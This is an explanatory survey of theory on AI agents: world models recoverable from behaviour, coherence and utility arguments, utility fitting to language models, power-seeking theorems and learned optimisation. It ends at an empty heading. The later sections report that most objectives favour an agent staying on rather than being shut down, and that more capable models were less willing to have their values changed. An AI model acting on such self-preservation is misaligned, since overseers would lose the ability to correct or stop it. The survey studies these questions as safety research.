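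Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent must go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is not. Staying at home also counts as failure. The agent always goes out, and it makes the right choice about the umbrella 99% of the time in either weather. The goal is certain success, so the loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats. The blurred copy takes an umbrella on a random half of days and has a loss of 0.693 nats. The difference is 0.683 nats and the correction is 0.046, so the agent must have at least 0.637 nats (0.92 bits) of information about the weather, which is exactly the amount it has. The extension's general formula gives only an upper limit on the correction, so an observer who knew only the loss would be able to guarantee less information than this.

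The original theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has any information about the weather here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the outcome, success or failure, has 0.08 bits, so the successful agent removes 0.92 bits. A blind policy of always staying at home makes failure certain and removes the whole bit. B is therefore at least 1 bit, which is more than the successful agent removes.

### How many bits an optimal policy reveals

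These bounds cover a single action. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with n states and m actions. The current state and action determine the probabilities of each next state. An observer doesn't know these probabilities and treats every possible set of them as equally likely. The agent's reward depends on the state, and at least two states have different rewards. Its policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

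With three states and two actions, a and b, there are eight policies. Let *aba* be the policy that takes a in the first state, b in the second and a in the third.

- Ties almost never happen. Two policies do equally well only if the probabilities balance exactly, and the environments where they do take up no volume in the space of all environments, just as a line takes up no area on a page.
- Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Take any environment where *aba* is best, and swap the effects of the two actions in the second state. The policy *aaa* now produces exactly the behaviour that *aba* produced before, so *aaa* is best. The swap matches every environment where *aba* is best with one where *aaa* is best and leaves volumes unchanged. Swaps in the other states extend this to all eight policies.

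Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to an eighth of what they were, which is 3 bits of information. This amount is the same whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period or long-run average reward. It is a very small part of a full description of the environment, which has twelve independent probabilities that could each take infinitely many digits to write down.

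The result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. It holds for equal probabilities and for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. For all other priors, n log₂ m is only an upper limit. An observer who is already 90% sure of the best action in each of three states, independently of the others, learns 3 × 0.47 = 1.4 bits.

Harwood and colleagues write that a policy contains information, but this information is available only to an observer who knows that the policy is optimal. The constant policy *aaa* contains 3 bits just as *aba* does, and so does a policy chosen by tossing three coins, provided that it turns out to be optimal. The claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, but an optimal policy is still evidence about how it was produced. With 100 states and four actions, a random policy would be optimal about once in 2²⁰⁰ tries, so if an agent has an optimal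 policy, then training, evolution or a designer almost certainly used information about the environment to produce it.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues recover much more than this, but they assume a more capable agent. Their agent accepts many goals, each a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The paper also assumes that the agent sees the full state, that its policy is deterministic, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the environment's probabilities don't change.

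Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens 35% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it out by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- turn right, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot commits itself with its first turn, so the observer can stop watching after that. The observer repeats the question for each value of k. These are the robot's chances around the point where its answer changes:

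| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An optimal robot turns right for every k up to 2 and left from 3 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.30. A robot with a failure rate of 10% might also turn right at k = 3, because its chance of success would be 0.49, which is more than nine tenths of the 0.51 it would have by turning left. It would then switch at 4, which gives an estimate of 0.40. At k = 2 and k = 4 it must turn the same way as the optimal robot, because the wrong turn would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth.

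In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each push. If the failure rate is 10%, the error can't exceed 0.16 with ten pushes or 0.016 with a thousand. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete world model. For any failure rate below 100%, the model becomes arbitrarily accurate if the agent can handle deep enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because a door that opens once in ten thousand pushes may look like one that never opens.

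Harwood and colleagues object that these goals seem unnatural, and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual probabilities. A gambler who always takes the better side of a bet on the door must know how often it opens, and the theorem could be read as a careful statement of that fact. Richens and colleagues describe the goals as simple choices between navigation tasks, and point out that the agent has to be good only at these, not at every possible goal. That is a fair reply for an agent competent at nearly everything. But a household robot could do its work very well and still be very bad at goals about how many times a door opens, and the theorem would then reveal little about it.

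### Short-sighted agents

The procedure fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, place no limits on any of the probabilities. If every action has the same effect, all policies are optimal whatever that effect is, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. To choose well, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

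This seems to conflict with the n log₂ m theorem, which applies even to reward over a single step, as long as the agent might start in any state. The two results differ in what counts as information. Learning that action a beats action b makes some environments more probable and others less so, which provides one bit of information when there are two actions. But it doesn't rule out any particular value for the chance that a succeeds. Richens and colleagues' proof also allows environments where all actions have the same effect, which have zero probability under Harwood and colleagues' prior.

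### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with goals of various lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked well on average. With a length setting of 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the setting to 600 reduced the error for the agents trained on 500 steps only to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was already recovering their mistaken beliefs accurately.

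However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the environment's probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from outside when the agent has one, even if the agent is too unreliable for the theorem to apply. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire a world model anyway.

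### Agents that act at random

Trained agents often have random policies, and an agent that sometimes turns left and sometimes right has no single switching point. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies with failure rates below one half. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to turn left than right. The limit of one half is needed because an agent could otherwise toss a coin for every goal of this kind, meet the required standard and reveal nothing. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also simplifies the goals to choices such as one between three openings in a row and five failures in a row. Comparing p³ with (1 − p)⁵, and likewise for other run lengths, locates p faster than the original method.

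*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, which suits agents like those in the experiment. Regret is the share of the best possible chance of success that an agent gives up. If one alternative succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, always choosing the worse one gives a regret of two thirds. An agent with a regret of 10% on this choice therefore picks the worse alternative 15% of the time. Low average regret limits how often the agent can be wrong on clear choices, and the observer can again estimate the probabilities from its answers.

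In the original theorem, the error shrinks to zero as goals get longer. Under the weaker assumption, the bound on average error never falls below roughly the average regret, so an agent with an average regret of 5% might know nothing about a few transitions and everything about the rest.

### Hidden states and memory

Most agents can't see the full state of the world. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random and will eventually push the door the required number of times without knowing that it has done so. Its only real decision is the first one, and to make it well, the agent must still know which alternative is more probable. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals were about what the agent observes rather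 than the true state, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

Nayebi does define success by observations, and so gets a different result. In each test, the agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow a set sequence of actions. An agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome, unless the chances are close to even. But its bets don't reveal the probabilities, because it bets the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the probabilities undetermined. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. Varying the lottery's odds reveals the event's probability, just as varying k does for the door.

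The bets also show when an agent needs a memory. Suppose an agent hears either a high or a low tone, then sees the same blank screen either way. A bell then rings 75% of the time if the tone was high and 25% of the time if it was low. An agent that doesn't retain the tone must bet on the bell equally often in both cases. Whatever that frequency is, its regret averages one third across the two cases. So if an agent's average regret is lower than that, something in the agent must differ according to which tone it heard. The argument covers only distinctions that affect which bet is best, so if the tone never did, an agent could forget it without increasing its regret.

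### Changed environments and causes

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a related result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a *causal* model, which describes what affects what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment.

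Suppose an agent's environment includes a barometer and the weather. To pursue goals while the environment stays unchanged, the agent needs to know how likely each combination of reading and weather is after each of its actions. It doesn't need to know whether the barometer affects the weather or the reverse, because the same probabilities can fit either case. But if somebody jams the barometer's needle, an agent that expects the weather to follow the needle will predict the weather wrongly. To cope with such changes, it has to know which one affects the other.

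The kind of world model that Richens and colleagues extract includes some causal information, since it gives the probable results of each action. Nayebi shows that it generally can't answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two buttons each open a door half the time. A single hidden coin flip might decide whether both buttons would work on a given occasion, or exactly one button might work each time. The probabilities for each button are the same either way. But if someone presses one button and the door stays shut, the other button would certainly have failed in the first case and certainly have worked in the second. An agent could be optimal at every goal like opening the door without any information about which case it is in.

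### From behaviour to structure

These theorems are steps towards solving what Altair calls the agent structure problem, whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. So far they establish only that the system contains information about the world. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claims about the form an internal model takes. Richens and colleagues state that their result shows a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

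A robot can pass the observer's test without doing any planning itself. Suppose an engineer works out the robot's best first turn for each value of k and puts the answers in a lookup table for it to follow. The entries are "right" for 0, 1 and 2 and "left" after that, so the observer can recover the door's probability from the point where they change. A table that covered every goal a versatile agent might meet would be impossibly long, which is a good reason to expect capable agents to compute their answers instead. But that argument depends on memory limits, which none of these theorems includes.

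Some of the stronger conclusions about structure also go further than the proofs. Nayebi derives "informational modularity" for agents tested on several separate families of bets. The proof shows only that the agent's memory must keep the distinctions each family requires, which a single undivided memory could also do. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have memories that match, up to a relabelling of their states. This assumes that neither memory keeps anything the tests don't require, and there is little reason to expect that of a large neural network.

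An agent may have an accurate world model but plan with it so badly that its choices reveal very little about the model. Inspecting the agent's internal activity could then uncover information that isn't apparent from its behaviour. To show that a network uses a model, researchers have to alter the part that seems to represent the world and check whether the network's actions change accordingly. They have done this when searching for planning inside trained networks.

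## Must capable agents maximise a utility function, and what follows if they do?

An agent with an accurate model of the world can still have conflicting preferences. For example, the agent might pay to swap an apple for a cherry today and pay again to swap back tomorrow. Many AI safety researchers have argued that sufficiently capable agents will avoid such waste, and that their choices will therefore maximise the expected value of a single utility function. The argument builds on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

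### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theory, starts from its four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
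- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when it gets Z the rest of the time. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers X with some small risk of Z to Y, and it prefers Y to Z with some small chance of X.

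Somebody who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for any amount of money violates Continuity.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a cinema ticket and a ticket to nothing. If we set the utility of a holiday to 1 and of nothing to 0, the agent's preferences determine every other utility. For example, if the agent values a guaranteed ticket exactly as much as a 70% chance of a holiday, the ticket's utility is 0.7. We can then predict choices that nobody has observed. The agent will prefer a 40% chance of a holiday to a 50% chance of a ticket, because their expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.35.

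### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. Philosophers have tried to supply one with money pumps, situations in which an agent that violates an axiom pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses them to defend each axiom in turn.

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with an apple and never looks ahead, it will pay a trader to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple. The agent then has the same apple and three pence less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

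An agent that looked ahead would stop partway, but a different sequence catches it too. The trader announces that the agent may pay a penny to keep its apple and end the dealings. If it doesn't pay, the trader will offer a banana for the apple, and if it refuses the banana, a cherry. The agent reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer, it would swap the apple for the cherry.
2. Refusing the banana therefore means ending up with the cherry. It prefers the banana, so it would accept the banana.
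3. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with the banana. It prefers the apple, even at the cost of a penny, so it pays.

It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer.

A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying the penny is dominated by refusing everything. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that AI safety researchers have built on such examples:

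1. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will therefore maximise expected utility.

People usually defend step 2 by arguing that training and competition penalise waste. If training scores an agent on its results, the agent will score lower when it uses up resources only to end up where it started.

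### Does maximising utility restrict behaviour?

Even if the argument succeeds, we may learn very little from it about what agents will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent that trades fruit in circles for ever, for example, maximises utility if its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and puts those with circular trading at the top. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, concludes that the theorem alone can't show that advanced agents will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

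Defenders of the argument reply that it was meant to apply to agents that care about outcomes. An agent that cares only about its fruit and its money loses by trading in circles. They add that training rarely rewards circular trading, so a preference for it is unlikely to survive. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the related claim that coherence arguments create pressure towards goal-directedness even if they don't guarantee it.

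These replies seem reasonable, but they concede Shah's logical point. The restriction on behaviour comes from the added premise that the agent cares about outcomes, and evidence for that premise must come from how developers train agents. An agent might also care partly about outcomes and partly about its own conduct, such as keeping promises or staying within its instructions. Such an agent can be coherent and still pass up profitable actions.

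### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes step 1 instead. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and neither is a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments, which use bets that guarantee a loss, do involve dominated strategies, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem in statistics comes closest to supporting step 1, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments use money pumps, and they rest on assumptions about how the agent will choose.

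The crucial axiom is Completeness, which looks harmless because an agent that has to choose will choose something. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If a person who prefers neither is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function fits these preferences, because if the lack of a preference meant equal utility, the album would have to be worth exactly as much as the egg both with and without the dollar.

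The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange, and then offers the egg alone for the album. Because the agent has no preference against either swap, it may accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

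Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness and never requires it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. If the policy forced the agent to take an option it liked less than another on offer, then by transitivity both would be worse than an option it had already turned down. An agent with foresight would never have turned that option down. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so they fail if Completeness does.

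One attempted rebuttal used money pumps to derive a preference ordering and then applied the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that an agent's immunity to money pumps shows only that its preferences contain no cycles. The preferences over the egg and the album contain no cycle, but no utility function represents them.

The transitivity assumption is more vulnerable. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must give up either transitivity or the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Violating transitivity exposes an agent to money pumps again, so Thornley's agent has to reject the other principle, which many people find hard to deny.

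Another reply is that the policy makes the agent look like a utility maximiser. An observer who saw it take the album and refuse the egg could assign the album a utility of 2, the egg with a dollar 1, and the egg alone 0. Those utilities fit one sequence of trades, but on another day the same agent might keep the egg, even if the trader had added a dollar to the album. To follow the policy, the agent must also remember which options it has rejected. Still, Thornley seems right that avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences. Even great skill requires little completeness, since chess programs play very well while ranking only positions on the board.

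### Fitting utilities to language models

Whether current AI systems have anything like a utility function is an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

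They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as a random quantity with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the answers and checked how well they predicted the rest.

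Models that scored higher on a standard exam for language models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time, since two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular. More capable models also came closer to satisfying the expected utility rule, under which the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

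Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

### Do the utilities survive a change of question?

In tests on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted long passages of computer code. None of these changes altered the rankings much.

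Larger changes had larger effects. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked for ratings of lives in the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and found much more uniform scores. Removing the midpoint produced a hierarchy of countries. A reader who reran the original experiment on GPT-4o changed each option to include who would die. The rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, although the order of the countries stayed the same.

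In the original question, the model chooses which piece of news is better, and news can imply more than the life it mentions. News that doctors saved an American from malaria also reveals that an American had malaria, which may be a sign of an outbreak. The study's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare such states of the world, and that different wordings imply different states. This reply defends the measurement but weakens the claim that GPT-4o values some people's lives at a tenth of others'.

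Some models also choose "A" whichever order the options come in. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues treat "always A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. But Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. A model indifferent between $3,000 and the car should take $3,100 over the car, whereas one with a preferential gap might still answer "A" in both orders. Choosing $10,000 over the car is consistent with either.

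### Newer tests of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a systematic version of this test. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote six variants of each, three more desirable and three less desirable. This gave 100 ladders of seven statements, which they compared with 30 fixed statements. A model that chooses a statement over an alternative should choose an improved version over the same alternative at least as often.

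Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the comparisons stayed consistent at every step of the ladder. The models could rank the steps themselves, picking the higher one in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two steps. Consistency didn't rise steadily with model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

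The test is too strict because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, even though win rates mostly rose along the ladder. It is also too lenient, because a model whose win rates stayed the same at every step would pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its win rates were notably flat. The score is therefore a poor measure of a model's overall coherence, but the reversals are real, and a fit to a fixed list of statements would not reveal them.

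A model's choices may be inconsistent because it has several preference orderings. Suppose a model draws with equal probability on three orderings, each listed from best to worst: apple, banana, cherry; banana, cherry, apple; and cherry, apple, banana. Each ordering is transitive, but together they make the model choose apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, each two thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven models. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

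The statistical test uses a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Almost every model failed this test on almost every task, even with the prompt and the order of options held fixed. A mixture of preference orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering did.

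However, the condition assumes that all utilities are equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise vary between options. Suppose A is always worth 2, B is always worth 1, and C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A then beats B every time but beats C only 58% of the time, so the choices fail the test even though a single ordering produced them. A true cycle like the one in the car dilemmas is stronger evidence of multiple orderings. Several models' answers to questions of fact, such as which isotope has the longer half-life, also required multiple orderings, so the orderings need not represent rival values.

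Models can do much better on a narrow task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between investment portfolios satisfied transitivity and continuity almost perfectly. But moving an option within the menu could change its apparent value, and adding an asset that nobody should want could change how strongly a model preferred one of the others.

### Do models act on their utilities?

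A utility function matters for safety mainly if it drives behaviour beyond answers to the questions used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations), promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The models ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

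Blind judges, also language models, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when they were told to make a special effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. The stakes also had some effect when the prize was plainly harmful: the models' work then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that would not explain why harmful prizes had an effect. For now, the fitted utilities predict answers to similar questions well, but they are weak evidence of what a model will work towards.

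### Why most objectives favour keeping options open

If a future agent maximises a utility function, it may be possible to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which function it is. For example, the agent might have to choose between door A, which leads to one outcome, and door B, which lets it choose between two others. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. The outcome behind A is best in two of them, and one of the outcomes behind B is best in the other four, so an optimal agent goes through B for most rankings.

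Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation in 2021. In any ranking with A's outcome at the top, swapping that outcome with one of those behind B produces a ranking that favours B. Each such ranking allows two swaps, and no two swaps produce the same ranking, so at least twice as many rankings favour B as favour A. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved the general version, in which B contains n separate copies of what A offers and at least n times as many versions of any objective favour B as favour A. An agent has many possible futures if it stays on but only one if it is switched off, so the theorem suggests that most objectives give it a reason to stay on.

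The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent acts optimally in an environment with finitely many states, and its reward depends on the states it visits.
- Relabelling outcomes must turn everything behind A into part of what is behind B, and must leave the full set of options unchanged. Having more options isn't enough. If A offers a choice of two prizes and B offers three different gambles between the same prizes, every objective is satisfied at least as well by A.
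- For the result about staying alive, the agent must care about the long run. An agent that cares mostly about the next moment may take an immediate reward and let itself be switched off.
- "Most" is a count of rearrangements of an objective. It isn't the probability that a real agent has one of them.

The first condition depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose there are two buttons behind door A that do nothing, and the agent can press either before the game ends. There is still only one final state behind A, but there are two histories, so if the objective ranks whole histories, the best of the four lies behind B only half the time. This argument must therefore also assume that agents care about states of the world, which is the premise missing from the coherence argument.

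### Agents that are not optimal

Trained policies make mistakes, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that such results don't require optimality. Their result covers *retargetable* decision rules, which can be redirected from A to B by rearranging the values of the outcomes. The table gives the three outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0, and the satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3.

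| Value behind A | Values behind B | Number of orderings | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer's chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 2 | A | B | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 2 | B | B | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 2 | B | A | 1 |

The maximiser goes through B in four of the six orderings, and so does the minimiser, which seeks the worst outcome. The satisficer goes through B two thirds of the time on average. Agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability also tend to go through B, as do agents that sample a few options and keep the best.

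An agent with no objective that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also go through B two thirds of the time. The theorem therefore depends on B leading to more outcomes, and an agent's choice of B doesn't show that it was seeking options.

A trained agent may also fail to be retargetable. If it never explores what is behind door B during training, it will keep choosing door A wherever the developers put the reward. Agents usually explore more than this in simple games, but nobody has shown that rearranging a modern language model's rewards would rearrange its choices to match.

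The more serious objection is that developers choose tasks and rewards for a purpose, rather than drawing objectives evenly from all possible rearrangements, and can deliberately reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that training has had some effect of this kind. More capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, while models of all abilities were moderately in favour of other kinds of power. Those preferences are far from a random draw, although the study also found that more capable models were less willing to have their values changed.

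### What can be predicted without knowing the goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what still holds under much weaker assumptions about rewards and environments. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. Tarsney doubts that avoiding sure losses would make agents maximise expected utility, but treats it as a standard assumption that they do. To represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney assumes that rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

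Power here means the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can normally do nothing and get what it would have got by dying. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

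The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power already imply that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results also concern what an agent will give up for power, since an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

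One might hope to fix this by measuring power on a scale, so that any two positions can be compared. Tarsney proves that no such scale can predict choices without further knowledge of the agent's goals. Take four outcomes and two kinds of power:

- Veto: the agent removes one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- Boost: the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

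An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and three at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict which power a typical agent will choose.

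Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents will seek power by default, but that it may be of little use for prediction. It is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every utility maximiser would want that power, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much to get it. Where many powerful agents and institutions hold one another in check, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might value, so an agent's choices depend much more on its particular goals.

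## Does training by optimisation produce systems that optimise?

The theorems about power apply to agents that already choose their actions by some objective, but training does not guarantee such an agent. Gradient descent produces a network that scores well on the training tasks, and the network might do this by pursuing an objective or by applying many heuristics. To distinguish these possibilities, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal computation.

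### Search on the inside

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal process rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap isn't an optimiser however well it keeps the water in. A trained network could qualify by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that scores best on its objective.

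A learned optimiser involves two objectives. Programmers choose the training objective, which gradient descent uses to improve the network. The network compares plans using the learned objective, which nobody chooses directly. Hubinger and colleagues add that the learned optimiser is the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm, and not a small agent inside it.

A heat-seeking missile shows how the search-based definition differs from one based on tendency. The missile turns towards its target, and turns again if the target swerves or the wind pushes it off course. It hits the target from many starting positions, so the missile and target together form an optimising system in Flint's sense. But if the missile calculates each turn from a fixed formula, without comparing possible turns, the search-based definition excludes it. Hubinger and colleagues chose that definition because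 they were worried about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective. They concede that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process tries candidates, scores them and keeps a good one. It can try any candidate at any time, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as the missile, gets only one attempt in the world. Each turn the missile makes uses time and fuel and changes which turns are possible later.

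Selection is much easier to measure because an observer can compare the chosen candidate with a random one from the same list. For the missile, the observer has to imagine random flights that never took place.

A chess program uses both selection and control. It selects each move by scoring many possible continuations on an internal board, and it uses those moves to control a game that it plays only once. The internal board matches the real one exactly, but a robot's model of a kitchen is only approximate, so a robot can be excellent at finding the best plan in its model and still drop the plates when it carries out that plan.

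Demski tried several ways to make the boundary between selection and control precise, and none quite worked. Selection processes often get perfect feedback on each candidate, but gradient descent still seems to be selection even though its feedback is noisy. In control, early choices usually affect later ones. But a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options on every pull, and this still seems to be control because every pull costs money. Another possible distinction is that only the end result matters in selection, while control has to do well throughout. Natural selection is a counterexample, since every generation has to survive. Demski came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

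### Searching now or looking up the answer

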